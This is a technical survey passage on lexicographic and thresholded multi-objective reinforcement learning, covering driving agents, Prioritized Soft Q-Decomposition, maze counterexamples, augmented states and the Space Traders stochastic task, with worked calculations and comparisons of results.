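The experiments in Li and Czarnecki (2019) used the traffic simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility). The car had to cross or turn at the junction of a major and a minor road in random traffic. It could brake or accelerate at three strengths, keep its speed, or change lanes. The baseline was a single DQN trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. The table gives violation rates in 1,000 random test episodes.

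| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with factored safety values | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| The same agent on a ring road | 3.5% | 0.4% | not applicable |

Li and Czarnecki tried several sets of weights for the baseline and found none that did much better. At one point in training the baseline's collision rate seemed to improve, but videos showed the car stopping abruptly in the middle of the road and waiting until all the traffic had gone.

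The gap between the first two rows is large, but the filter may not account for all of it. The ranked agent also had hand-written rules, a separate network for traffic rules and its own way of exploring.

Factoring reduced the training needed for a good policy from 3 million steps to 500,000. Each step took nearly twice as long, so training time fell by about two-thirds.

The agent was not trained on the ring road. It could handle the new layout because its input describes roads by the relations between vehicles, such as "ahead", "merging" or "crossing", rather than by their shape. The best agent still crashed about once in 28 episodes, even though it received the exact positions and speeds of the cars around it.

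### Later agents with a discrete list of actions

*Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Giuseppi and Pietrabissa, 2020) returned to fixed thresholds but left the cap out of the update. Its objectives are costs that must stay below set limits, and it trains one network per cost independently. The limits are applied only when the agent chooses an action, so a user can change them without retraining. The drawback is that each network's values assume the agent will try to reduce only that cost from the next step on. In the example of the starving ass, the same assumption makes the agent keep waiting.

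Q-learning's bias towards optimistic estimates is also more serious with a fixed limit, because an action that will exceed the limit may appear to stay within it. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa used double Q-learning in their simulations to reduce this bias.

*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2021) builds directly on Li and Czarnecki's method. The simulated car drove among up to 30 nearby pedestrians in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator, with safety ranked above speed. An action passed the safety filter if its value was at least a set percentage of the best action's value. This rule is risky when values are negative. If the best action is worth −2, 90% of that is −1.8, which no action reaches, so only the best action remains. Deshpande and colleagues describe their safety rewards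 as penalties, so with a percentage below 100 the filter may in effect have applied strict lexicographic order.

The experiments covered two network designs, one with a memory of recent observations. In 100 episodes on unfamiliar maps, neither ranked agent collided, while agents trained on the plain sum of the two rewards collided in 4% and 2% of episodes. The ranked agents were also faster, averaging 5.5 and 6.0 metres per second compared with 3.4 and 5.1. The difference in speed is more convincing than the difference in safety, because an agent that collides in 2% of episodes has a 13% chance of completing 100 without a collision.

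### Tolerances on distributions of returns

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent driving agent that ranks five objectives: safety, risk (such as keeping a distance from other cars), lane keeping, progress and comfort. Its network builds on the implicit quantile network (IQN), which estimates the whole distribution of an action's possible returns, whereas a DQN estimates only the average.

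To compare actions on one objective, the agent first puts the estimated returns on a common scale. It then takes the best value that any action offers at each quantile (such as the median, or the level that only one return in ten falls below). These values form an ideal profile, and an action's score is the negative of its average distance from that profile. Two actions tie if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε.

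Abouelazm and colleagues' formulas reduce to a comparison of averages, although they present the method as a comparison of full distributions. No action can lie above the ideal profile, so an action's average distance is the profile's average minus the action's average. When the agent subtracts one score from another, the profile cancels. Suppose action A has returns of 0 and 10 at two quantiles, and action B has 4 and 5. The profile is 4 and 10, and the average distances are 2 for A and 2.5 for B. The difference of 0.5 is also the difference between the actions' averages, 5 and 4.5. With a strict ranking of objectives, the method is therefore close to Li and Czarnecki's filter, except that it measures the slack relative to the spread of the estimated returns.

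The tests took place at intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, with a camera and a laser scanner as sensors. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the collision rate.

| Agent | Traffic density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, weighted sum | 74% / 25% | 51% / 47% | 43% / 54% |
| One value per objective, averaged | 59% / 40% | 37% / 62% | 39% / 60% |
| Ranked, ε = 0.4 | 76% / 22% | 58% / 40% | 46% / 51% |
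| Ranked, ε = 0.2 | 82% / 18% | 68% / 31% | 64% / 35% |

The smaller tolerance helped at every density, and most in dense traffic, where the ranked agent with ε = 0.4 was barely better than the weighted sum. Even the best agent collided in about a third of the episodes at the highest density. The figures are averages over three training runs with three evaluations each.

Scoring actions by their worst outcomes, or by a mix of average and variance, gave lower success rates than the weighted sum at every density. Abouelazm and colleagues say this is because these scores lose information about the distribution. That can't be the explanation if their own score depends only on averages. The scale of the tolerance may matter more, since the agents with worst-outcome and average-variance scores used ε = 0.4 with a different kind of score.

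Another comparison tests the effect of restricting the maximum in each objective's update to actions that pass the filter, as the agents in the table do. Li and Czarnecki's update already has this restriction, although Abouelazm and colleagues write that it and other earlier methods use the maximum over all actions. With ε = 0.2, the restriction raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points at the two higher densities and did not change it at the lowest. The collision rate was also 2 to 4 points higher with the restriction at all three densities, so its benefit for safety is unclear.

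Restricting the update made a clearer difference when risk and lane keeping were not ranked relative to each other. In the densest traffic, the success rate was 64% with the restriction and 50% without it.

### Continuous actions: Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition

In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues adapted the filter to continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm.

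In Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition (PSQD), each objective i except the last defines a region of near-optimal actions in every state, containing every action whose value is within a slack ηᵢ of the best. Rietz and colleagues call this region the action indifference space. When the agent pursues objective n, it may use only actions in the regions of all higher-ranked objectives.

This leaves little room for the lower objectives if the agent knows only one good action for each higher one. PSQD therefore uses soft Q-learning, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. The best policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), so if one action's value is higher than another's by 1, the agent picks it about 2.7 times as often. The combined value for n objectives is

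Q(s, a) = Qₙ(s, a) + ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a)

where cᵢ is 1 if the action is in region i and 0 if it is not. Since ln 1 = 0, permitted actions keep their value for objective n. The logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, so the agent never picks an action outside a region, however high its Qₙ.

Training has three stages:

1. The agent learns each objective separately and keeps the networks and the data.
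2. It combines the networks with the formula above, which gives a usable policy without further training.
3. It continues to train Q₂ with only the actions in the region for objective 1, then Q₃ with only those in the regions for objectives 1 and 2, and so on.

The third stage is necessary because Q₂ was learned separately, as if every action would be available later. Separately learned regions may not overlap, for instance if one objective rewards moving left and another rewards moving right. Adapting the objectives in order prevents this, because the region for objective 2 then lies inside the region for objective 1.

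The agent can do this training without new experience by reusing the first stage's data and discarding every step whose action is outside the permitted regions. To find permitted actions in a large action space, it samples from the policies learned for the higher-ranked objectives, whose actions mostly fall inside their own regions. It rejects samples that fall outside at least one region and weights the rest by exp(Qₙ).

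Rietz and colleagues prove that the third stage converges if tables store the values, but the proof does not cover neural networks. As in lexicographic value iteration, the regions limit the loss from each choice, but small losses can still add up.

The main experiment used a flat map with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The agent's first priority was to avoid the obstacle, and its second was to reach the top of the map. The combined policy from stage 2 never hit the obstacle, but from some starting points it went straight up into the hollow and got stuck. After adaptation, the agent drove out of the hollow and around the obstacle. It collected about as much reward as a reference path planner, whether it adapted with new experience or only with stored data.

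Rietz and colleagues then compared PSQD with five alternatives on the same map. Two were standard algorithms for continuous actions with an added penalty for departing from the policy learned for obstacle avoidance. Another was a version of PSQD that replaced the ban on forbidden actions with a penalty of 100. Only PSQD had no collisions while learning the second objective. Some of the others received more reward for that objective because they took the shorter route through the obstacle.

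In another test, a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions had to reach a point without entering a block of forbidden space. PSQD avoided the block even before adaptation, whereas an agent that added the two Q-functions moved through it. The comparisons show that penalties and sums don't reliably enforce a ranking, but they didn't include any lexicographic methods other than PSQD.

The designer still has to choose each η by hand, on the scale of the Q-values that a network has learned. Rietz and colleagues suggest looking at the Q-function in a few important states and setting η to exclude the undesired actions. This requires the designer to know which states matter and which actions are bad in them. Fixed thresholds raise a similar problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which discusses agents that put obeying norms before reward, describes the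 choice of threshold values as somewhat arbitrary.

Qiu and colleagues object that PSQD can fail when the objectives' Q-values differ in scale, and that it needs a computationally intensive search over actions. They did not test their own method against it. Scale mainly matters for choosing the slack η. Multiplying an objective's rewards by ten also multiplies the gaps between its actions' Q-values by about ten, so the same η allows fewer actions.

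Some recent work ranks the stages of training instead of filtering actions. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns separate Q-functions for cost and reward from stored data, as PSQD can. It uses the cost values to train a policy towards safety, then fine-tunes the same policy for reward. The second stage could undo the first, so it includes a penalty on cost that grows while the total cost is above its limit. The method does not rule out unsafe actions in particular states, so safety depends on how well the penalty preserves what the policy learned in the first stage.

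## Failures in tasks of several steps

Thresholded Q-learning can choose badly even if every value estimate is exact and nothing in the task is random, because a threshold applies to the whole episode but the filter compares it with the value of the remaining steps only.

### Reward the agent has already received

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, demonstrate the problem on Deep Sea Treasure with the objectives swapped, so that time has the threshold and treasure comes second. With a limit of 16 steps (τ = −16), the submarine's best option is to fetch the treasure of 50 in 14 steps. After 13 steps, when it is directly above that treasure, it should dive. But the treasure of 124 is six steps away, and −6 is above −16, so moving right passes the filter. The submarine reaches the richer treasure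 after 19 steps, three over the limit.

This mistake also makes earlier choices worse. Near the start, the agent learns that most routes lead to trips that are too long, so it rejects them. Working backward through the whole grid gives a policy that fetches a treasure worth 2. In 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each, the agent that ignored the time already used did very poorly on treasure. A second agent, which added that time to its values before applying the threshold, learned to fetch the treasure worth 50.

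With positive rewards, the filter errs in the other direction. Suppose the threshold on objective 1 is 10, and a state offers two actions whose future returns on the two objectives are (4, 9) and (8, 3). An agent that arrives with 6 already collected on objective 1 should take the first action, which brings its total to exactly 10 and is better on objective 2. An agent that arrives with 2 needs the second action to reach 10. But the filter compares only the future returns, 4 and 8, with the threshold. Both are below 10, so the agent takes the second action every time.

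The Bellman equation breaks down for the same reason. Q-learning relies on past reward never changing which option is best. Under a threshold, adding the same past reward to every option can lift one over the line and leave another below it. If P₁ is the discounted reward collected for objective 1 in the first t steps, the correct test is

P₁ + γᵗ Q₁(s, a) ≥ τ₁

whereas the filter only checks whether Q₁(s, a) ≥ τ₁. Two agents in the same state may need different actions, so a single table entry cannot be right for both.

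A slack avoids this mistake because the past reward cancels out when the agent compares actions. But the agent has no record of how much slack it has used, so it can give up the same amount again at the next step.

### Which tasks cause trouble

Tercan and Prabhu classify tasks by the kinds of objectives they combine:

- A **constrained** objective has a threshold or slack. Every objective except the last is constrained.
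- A **terminating** objective pushes the agent to end the episode, because episodes that run on score lower than episodes that end.
- An **endpoint** objective gives reward only in terminal states.
- A **path** objective gives reward in at least one state before the end.

They use these terms to sort the published results:

| Constrained objective | Last objective | Result | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
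| Endpoint (treasure) | Terminating (time) | Worked | Deep Sea Treasure |
| Endpoint, non-terminating (crash penalty) | Not classified | Worked | Li and Czarnecki's driving task |
| Path | Not classified | Failed | The 2011 experiments |
| Endpoint, terminating (reward for reaching a goal) | Non-terminating (avoiding bad tiles) | Failed | Tercan and Prabhu's first maze |

According to Tercan and Prabhu, only one earlier work, the 2011 comparison of TLQ with weighted sums, demonstrated a failure of TLQ. The comparison found that TLQ does not work with a constrained path objective, because it can't account for rewards the agent has already received.

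The two successes are single case studies, with no claims about other tasks of the same type. The driving task also fits its row only loosely. Its safety objective penalised near-collisions as well as crashes, and its traffic objective penalised the car for failing to proceed, so at least the traffic objective is a path objective.

Endpoint rewards and a terminating last objective aren't always enough either. In the Fruit Tree Navigation benchmark, the agent chooses left or right five times and then receives a fruit with six nutrient values. TLQ failed to find the desired fruit, and Tercan and Prabhu suggest that it failed because of the number of objectives.

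### A goal the agent need not reach

The first maze is a grid of nine cells. The agent starts at S, and the episode ends when it reaches G. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is.

```
.  G  .
H  H  .
.  S  .
```

Objective 1 gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, G. Objective 2 gives a reward of −5 for entering a bad tile, marked H. The direct route goes up twice and crosses one bad tile. The detour goes right, up, up and left, and avoids the bad tiles. A designer who ranks reaching the goal above avoiding bad tiles may well want the detour.

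With γ = 0.9, the exact values for objective 1 are as follows.

| Position | Action | Steps to G if the agent then takes the shortest way | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Up, over the bad tile | 2 | 0.9 |
| S | Down, into the edge | 3 | 0.81 |
| S | Right, to begin the detour | 4 | 0.729 |
| Top right corner | Left, to G | 1 | 1 |
| Top right corner | Right, into the edge | 2 | 0.9 |

The 1998 capped update always produces the direct route. Only the last step can have the full capped value τ, and this value is multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier step. Moving up from S therefore has the highest capped value for any positive threshold, so objective 2 never affects the choice.

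Tercan (2022), in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*, also considers applying the threshold to uncapped values when the agent selects an action. In this maze, that leads to three outcomes:

- If τ is above 0.81, the agent goes straight up over the bad tile.
- If τ is above 0.729 and at most 0.81, moving down into the edge also passes. It costs nothing on objective 2, so the agent stays at S forever.
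- If τ is 0.729 or lower, the detour passes, but so does bumping into an edge at any point along it. Objective 2 is indifferent between finishing and waiting.

In the last case, an agent that breaks ties at random would eventually reach G, but one that always breaks them the same way may never get there. Without discounting, the same is true at any threshold up to 1, because every action has a value of 1 as long as G remains reachable.

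A slack η leads to two requirements that conflict. In the top right corner, the agent has to reject bumping into the edge, which is worth 0.1 less than moving left, so η must be below 0.1. At S it has to accept the detour, which is worth 0.171 less than moving up, so η must be at least 0.171. For a general discount factor, both hold only if

γ(1 − γ²) ≤ η < 1 − γ

which requires γ + γ² < 1, or γ below about 0.62. Designers normally set γ close to 1.

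Even a low discount factor would not solve the problem. At S, moving down into the edge loses γ(1 − γ) compared with moving up, and the detour always loses more, γ(1 − γ²). Any slack large enough to allow the detour therefore also allows the agent to stand still at S. Meeting the limit of 0.62 that Tercan and Prabhu derive for the discount factor is necessary but not sufficient.

Setting the slack as a percentage has the same effect. The detour keeps 81% of the best action's value and one step of waiting keeps 90%, so a rule that permits the detour also permits waiting repeatedly. Replacing the reward at G with a penalty of 1 for every step that doesn't reach it doesn't help either. Without discounting, the detour's total penalty is then 2 more than the direct route's, while waiting one step in the corner adds only 1 compared with finishing.

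As in the example of the starving ass, each value is calculated as if the agent will head for its goal from the next step on, so Li and Czarnecki's warning about arbitrarily bad policies applies here too. In the top right corner, every bump into the edge has a value of 0.9, but a policy of bumping forever is worth 0. If the reward at G and the threshold were both a million times higher, the policy would still be worth 0. Li and Czarnecki therefore consider the fixed-threshold method suitable only for tasks where small local imperfections are acceptable.

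A slack of η limits the total loss to η / (1 − γ). That limit is no help here, because a slack of 0.171 allows a loss of 1.71, which is more than the whole reward.

### The same detour early and late

A small penalty per step on objective 2 would lead the agent to the goal in the first maze, much as the time objective does in Deep Sea Treasure. The second maze has a problem that this penalty would not fix. Tiles marked H carry a penalty of 5, and tiles marked h carry a penalty of 4.

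```
.  G  .
H  H  .
.  .  .
.  h  h
.  .  .
.  .  .
.  .  .
.  h  h
.  .  .
H  H  .
.  S  .
```

Going around any one of the four rows and returning to the middle column takes two extra steps. Tercan and Prabhu consider it natural to avoid the H tiles and accept the h tiles, since the detours are equally long and the H tiles are worse. The table gives the values for objective 1 at the middle-column tile just before each row, with γ = 0.9.

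| Row ahead | Straight on | Detour | Loss | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First H row | 0.387 | 0.314 | 0.074 | Yes |
| First h row | 0.478 | 0.387 | 0.091 | No |
| Second h row | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 | No |
| Last H row | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.171 | Yes |

Values rise as the agent approaches G, so a fixed threshold becomes easier to meet. A threshold low enough to allow the first detour therefore allows all the others, and the agent avoids every bad tile and takes 16 steps. A slack has the opposite bias, because the same two extra steps reduce the value more near G. A slack wide enough to allow the last detour also allows the three before it.

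In this maze, though, a slack can produce the desired policy. The right-hand column is open at both H rows, so the agent can move right at S, go up ten cells and turn left at the top. This route takes 12 steps and crosses two h tiles. A slack of 0.08 permits the first move right but not the loss of 0.091 needed to get around the first h row. If objective 2 includes a small undiscounted cost per step, the agent follows this route and never has to decide in front of the last H row. Tercan and Prabhu's argument would hold for slacks in a maze that forced the agent back to the middle column before each row, and it holds for fixed thresholds in both versions of the maze.

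A designer could set a different threshold or slack for each part of the maze, but Tercan points out that this takes considerable effort and makes thresholds much less intuitive. The designer would also need to know roughly how far each state is from the goal, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

### Attempts to correct the values

Waiting passes the filter because its value assumes that the agent will soon move on. Tercan and Prabhu first tried to remove this assumption by replacing the Q-learning update with SARSA's, which uses the action the agent actually takes next. In their experiments, the policy oscillated constantly. They attribute this to an unmet condition of SARSA's convergence proof, which requires the agent to choose the highest-valued action in the long run. An agent with a threshold passes over the best action for objective 1 if another is good enough.

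Their second attempt, cyclic action selection, changed how the agent chooses actions instead. The agent filters by objective 1, then filters by objective 2 with a separate threshold or slack, and finally takes the remaining action with the highest value for objective 1. In the top right corner of the first maze, moving left and bumping into the edge are equally good for objective 2, so the agent chooses between them by their values for objective 1 and reaches G.

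But with exact values, the agent would never reach that corner. At S, bumping into the edge and starting the detour both avoid the bad tiles, and bumping has the higher value for objective 1 (0.81 against 0.729). The 2021 paper by Vamplew and colleagues uses objective 1 in a similar way to break exact ties on objective 2, so its agent would stay at S for the same reason. Tercan and Prabhu found that the success of cyclic selection depended heavily on both settings. The method also needs a threshold for the last objective, which TLO was meant to leave open-ended.

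A third method, called informed targets, changes the update for objective 1. To value the next state, the agent takes the action that is best for objective 2 among those that pass the filter, and uses that action's value for objective 1. The value of waiting then reflects that the agent may wait again.

The values can cycle, as they do in the starving ass example when the agent uses the chosen action's values. In the top right corner, with a threshold of 0.8, the value of bumping into the edge falls from 0.9 until that action fails the filter, then rises again once moving left is the only action that passes.

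Tercan and Prabhu reduce the effect with a buffer that makes the filter inside the update slightly looser than the one the agent uses to act. The values still oscillate, but in a range that doesn't change the agent's behaviour. However, the policy the agent settles on depends on its initial estimates. They worked out the method for only two objectives, and it doesn't solve the problem of early and late detours.

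### Adding the past to the state

The remaining fix is to give the agent an augmented state, which combines the environment's state with the discounted reward collected so far in the episode. The agent can then add its past reward to its estimate of future reward and compare the total with the threshold. Vamplew and Foale credit the term "augmented state" to Geibel.

In their 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues add that the record must include the number of steps taken, or equivalently γᵗ. Suppose an agent has collected 5, needs a total of 10 to meet its threshold, and is in a state from which it can earn another 6. With γ = 0.9, it reaches 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4 if it has taken one step so far. If it has taken three, it reaches 5 + 0.729 × 6 = 9.37. The state and the reward so far are the same in both cases, but the agent can meet the threshold only in the first.

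Tracking the step count also solves both mazes when rewards are discounted. In the first, a threshold of 0.72 on the whole episode means a deadline of four steps. The agent can wait once at S, but then it has to cross the bad tile to arrive in time. Starting the detour at once is therefore better on objective 2, and after that the agent can't wait without missing the deadline. In the second maze, a threshold of 0.31 means a deadline of 12 steps, and the route up the right-hand column does best on objective 2 among those that meet it. Without discounting, however, the number of steps doesn't affect the total, so the agent can still put off arriving forever.

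Some tasks don't need the full record. If neither the environment nor the policy is random, the agent always arrives in a given state with the same past reward, so it can keep a smaller table. It still has to add the past reward before applying the threshold. Vamplew and colleagues also exempt tasks that give no reward before the last step. The first maze isn't one of these, because entering a bad tile subtracts 5 from objective 2 before the episode ends.

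### A trip with a toll budget

Tercan and Prabhu use the augmented state to turn two objectives into one reward. In their example, a driver wants the most enjoyable destination within a toll budget of B dollars. The employer pays the tolls, so the driver gains nothing by spending less. The augmented state is (s, c), where s is the current city and c is the money left. The reward is

- 0 until the car reaches a final destination;
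- the pleasure p of the destination if c ≥ 0 on arrival;
- λc if c < 0, where λ is a positive penalty rate.

Suppose the budget is $10 and the car has spent $6 to reach a junction. From there, a museum town costs another $3 and has a pleasure of 5, while a beach costs another $8 and has a pleasure of 9. The ordinary filter compares $8 with $10 and accepts the beach, for a total of $14. The augmented state includes the $4 the car has left. The museum town then earns 5 and the beach earns −4λ, so the car goes to the museum town. With $9 left at the same junction, it would go to the beach.

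Since there is now only one reward, ordinary Q-learning applies, and its convergence proof holds if there are finitely many possible amounts of money. Learning may still be slow. Until the agent discovers how to stay within the budget, every destination it reaches gives a negative reward, so continuing to drive looks better than arriving.

If the driver also enjoys places along the way, the reward can include each city's pleasure when the car reaches it. Tercan and Prabhu then subtract a constant from the final reward of any trip over budget. The constant must exceed the total pleasure of any possible trip, so that pleasure can never make up for overspending.

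They prove that the new reward ranks completed trips in the same order as the thresholds, except that it ignores pleasure when two trips exceed the budget by the same amount. The proof compares single trips, so it doesn't cover policies whose trips vary at random.

Suppose the car is at the junction with $4 left and can also take a ferry to an island with a pleasure of 20. The ferry costs $4 in nine cases out of ten and $6 in the tenth. With λ = 1, the average reward for the ferry is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 2 = 17.8, compared with 5 for the museum town, so the car takes the ferry and exceeds its budget on one trip in ten. The thresholded order would rank the museum town higher under SER, because the ferry's average cost of $4.20 exceeds the budget, and under ESR, because some ferry trips exceed it.

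The car chooses the museum town only if λ is above 65. If the ferry cost too much only once in a hundred trips, λ would have to be above 740. No fixed λ works for every probability, so λ acts as the kind of exchange rate between money and pleasure that a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

The record of past reward is still useful when outcomes are random, because the agent can use it to respond to what has happened. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses which of the two to receive next. Its utility is the lower of its two totals. An agent with the record can always choose the reward it lacks and get a utility of 4, whereas every policy without the record, including one that chooses at random, averages 2.

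The augmented state also makes the learning problem larger. If tolls are in whole dollars, a budget of $10 requires 11 entries per city and action, one for each amount from 0 to 10, and more for overspending. Each additional path objective multiplies the number of entries. With several thresholds, the designer also has to find out which ones the agent can meet together, for example by solving a series of constrained problems.

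Tercan and Prabhu prefer an alternative that adjusts the policy directly instead of learning optimal values. In 7 of 10 training runs on a maze with a constrained path objective, it found policies that succeeded in 90% of episodes. It did so in 4 of 10 runs on a maze with a constrained endpoint objective.

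## Failures when outcomes are random

Adding a record of past reward to the state isn't enough if a threshold applies to the average over many episodes (SER), because the right action in one state can depend on what happens in episodes that never reach that state.

Researchers in planning, where the agent usually knows the transition probabilities in advance, first described this problem. In *Model-Lite Planning*, Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati give an example in which the first action costs 1 and leads at random to one of two branches, each with two possible plans.

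| Branch | Probability of the branch | Plan | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | Thorough | 1 | 50 |
| First | 0.2 | Cheap | 0.5 | 10 |
| Second | 0.8 | Persist | 0.75 | 30 |
| Second | 0.8 | Give up | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has to succeed in at least 60% of episodes at the lowest average cost. If it applies the threshold within each branch, it rejects the cheap plan because that plan's 50% success rate is below 60%. It then uses the thorough plan in the first branch and persists in the second, which gives a success rate of 80% at an average cost of 35. With the cheap plan in the first branch, it would succeed in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70% of episodes at an average cost of only 27.

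The cheap plan is acceptable only because the first branch is rare. If the first branch had a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, using the cheap plan in the first and persisting in the second would succeed in 55% of episodes. The agent should then use the thorough plan in the first branch and give up in the second, for a success rate of 80% at a cost of 41. The best choice changes in both branches, although the plans are the same.

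Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley pointed out in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that Q-learning has the same problem. They credit the analysis to a 2007 report by Bryce and colleagues, which reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked. Q-learning assumes that an agent can identify the best action from what it knows in its current state, but here the agent also needs to know how likely the other branch is and what it would do there.

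### Random rewards

Randomness is easier to handle if it affects only the rewards and not the next state. In their later paper on random environments, Vamplew and colleagues use a two-step task. The first step gives 1 or 3 on objective 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses among five actions, and its total on objective 1 should reach 4.4.

An agent that records the reward it received takes one action after a 1 and another after a 3, so that every episode reaches the threshold. This policy averages 4.6 on objective 1 and 5 on objective 2, and it is the best policy under ESR. Under SER, an agent can do better by always taking an action that gives (2.5, 6), for an average of (4.5, 6) per episode.

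To find this policy, Vamplew and colleagues replace the reward received with its expected value, which is 2 in every episode. The agent calculates 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, so the action meets the threshold. In 19 of 20 runs, the agent learned the right policy. In the other run, the first reward happened to average 1.891 during training, so the estimated total was 4.391 and the action narrowly missed the threshold.

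Vamplew and colleagues look for deterministic policies, which don't choose at random, because large swings between episodes can be a problem even when the average matters most. In their example, a fishing company needs a good average catch for its cash flow, but it may not be able to store a very large catch, and a small one may disappoint customers.

### Space Traders

Expected rewards are no longer enough when chance also determines the next state. Vamplew and colleagues designed a task called Space Traders to show this. A trader leaves its home planet, A, to deliver a shipment to planet B, then returns to A with the payment. Objective 1 gives 1 for a safe return and 0 otherwise, so its average is the success rate. Objective 2 is the time taken.

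The trader chooses one of three routes on each leg. Pirates may attack on the direct route, the indirect route is safe but slow, and the teleporter takes no time but fails more often. A failure ends the episode.

| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if successful | Time if not | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
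| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trader chooses one of three routes on each leg, so there are nine deterministic policies. The next table gives the success rate and average time for each. For example, a trader that goes out directly and returns indirectly takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 on average, because only 90% of trips include a return leg.

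| Route out | Indirect return | Direct return | Teleport return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 22 | 90%, 19.9 | 85%, 12 |
| Direct | 90%, 14.5 | 81%, 12.6 | 76.5%, 5.5 |
| Teleport | 85%, 8.5 | 76.5%, 6.7 | 72.25%, 0 |

The trader should minimise its average time while succeeding on at least 88% of trips. Three policies meet this threshold: indirect both ways (II), indirect then direct (ID), and direct then indirect (DI), which is the fastest of the three.

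With exact values, thresholded Q-learning chooses ID instead:

1. At B, the teleporter's success rate of 0.85 is below 0.88, so the filter removes it. The direct and indirect routes both pass, and the trader takes the direct one because it is faster.
2. The values at A therefore assume a direct return. The success rates are 0.9 for going out indirectly, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for going out directly and 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 for teleporting.
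3. Only the indirect route passes at A, so the trader takes it.

ID succeeds as often as DI but takes 5.4 units of time longer, so DI dominates it.

The mistake occurs at B. If the trader always goes out directly, it loses one trip in ten before reaching B, so the return must succeed with a probability of at least 0.88 / 0.9 ≈ 0.978, and only the indirect route does. If it always goes out indirectly, a return that succeeds with a probability of 0.88 is enough. In both cases, a trader that has reached B has received a reward of 0 on objective 1. The expected reward from the first leg is also 0, so neither record reflects the lost trips. The recorded time depends on the route, but the agent only adds it to its time estimates.

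A slack doesn't find DI either. At B, the direct route's success rate is 0.1 below the best and the teleporter's is 0.15 below. If A and B use the same slack, a value below 0.1 gives II. From 0.1 up to 0.15, the trader returns directly, so the values at A are again 0.9, 0.81 and 0.765, which puts the direct route out 0.09 below the best and the teleporter 0.135 below. With a slack from 0.1 up to 0.135, the trader goes directly both ways and succeeds on only 81% of trips. From 0.135 up to 0.15, it teleports out, returns directly and succeeds on 76.5%. With a slack of 0.15 or more, it teleports both ways.

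### Attempts to add the missing information

Ding and colleagues tested several ways to help Q-learning find the best policy. Each condition had 20 runs of 20,000 episodes. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, which reduces random errors in the estimates. Results with a constant rate were less consistent. The table shows how many runs in each condition ended with the best policy.

| Method | Original task | With an extra state | With times swapped |
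|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with expected rewards | 0 | – | – |
| Redesigned reward | 20 | 0 | – |
| Global statistics (MOSS) | 20 | – | 0 |
| Whole policy chosen at the start | 20 | 20 | 19 |

Ordinary thresholded Q-learning ended with ID in all 20 runs. The calculation with exact values predicts the same result, so more accurate estimates alone can't fix the problem.

**Redesigned reward.** The first change adds a reward of −1 on objective 1 whenever a trip fails. Returns now range from −1 to 1, so a success rate of 88% corresponds to a threshold of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The direct route out has an expected reward of −0.1, which the trader at B adds to the expected reward of each route back. The direct route back is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold. The indirect route back is worth 1, for a total of 0.9, which is above it. The trader therefore takes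 the indirect route back, and all 20 runs ended with DI.

The variant with an extra state delays the −1 for a failed direct trip by one step. In this variant, a trader that reaches B by the direct route once again has an expected reward of 0, and all 20 runs ended with ID. Ding and colleagues conclude that designing a suitable reward may be difficult or impossible for some tasks.

The redesigned reward can also fail without the extra state. The totals at B include the penalty for failed trips but still treat reaching B as certain, so they are too high. Suppose the required success rate is 82%, which makes the threshold 0.64. After teleporting out, returning directly passes with a total of −0.15 + 0.8 = 0.65, although that policy's true average is 0.53. Because the trader would return directly, teleporting out fails the filter at A. The trader instead goes out indirectly and teleports back,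 which takes 12 units of time, while teleporting out and returning indirectly takes 8.5 and has the same success rate of 85%.

**Global statistics.** Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS) estimates how each action affects the average over all episodes. For an action a in state s, it calculates

U(a) = p (P + Q(s, a)) + (1 − p) E

where p is the share of episodes that visit s, P is the average reward collected before reaching s, and E is the average return in episodes that don't visit s. The agent applies the threshold to U instead of Q. If the trader goes out directly, p is 0.9 at B, and P and E are both 0 on objective 1. A direct return then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fails, while an indirect return scores 0.9 and passes. MOSS found DI in all 20 runs on the original task.

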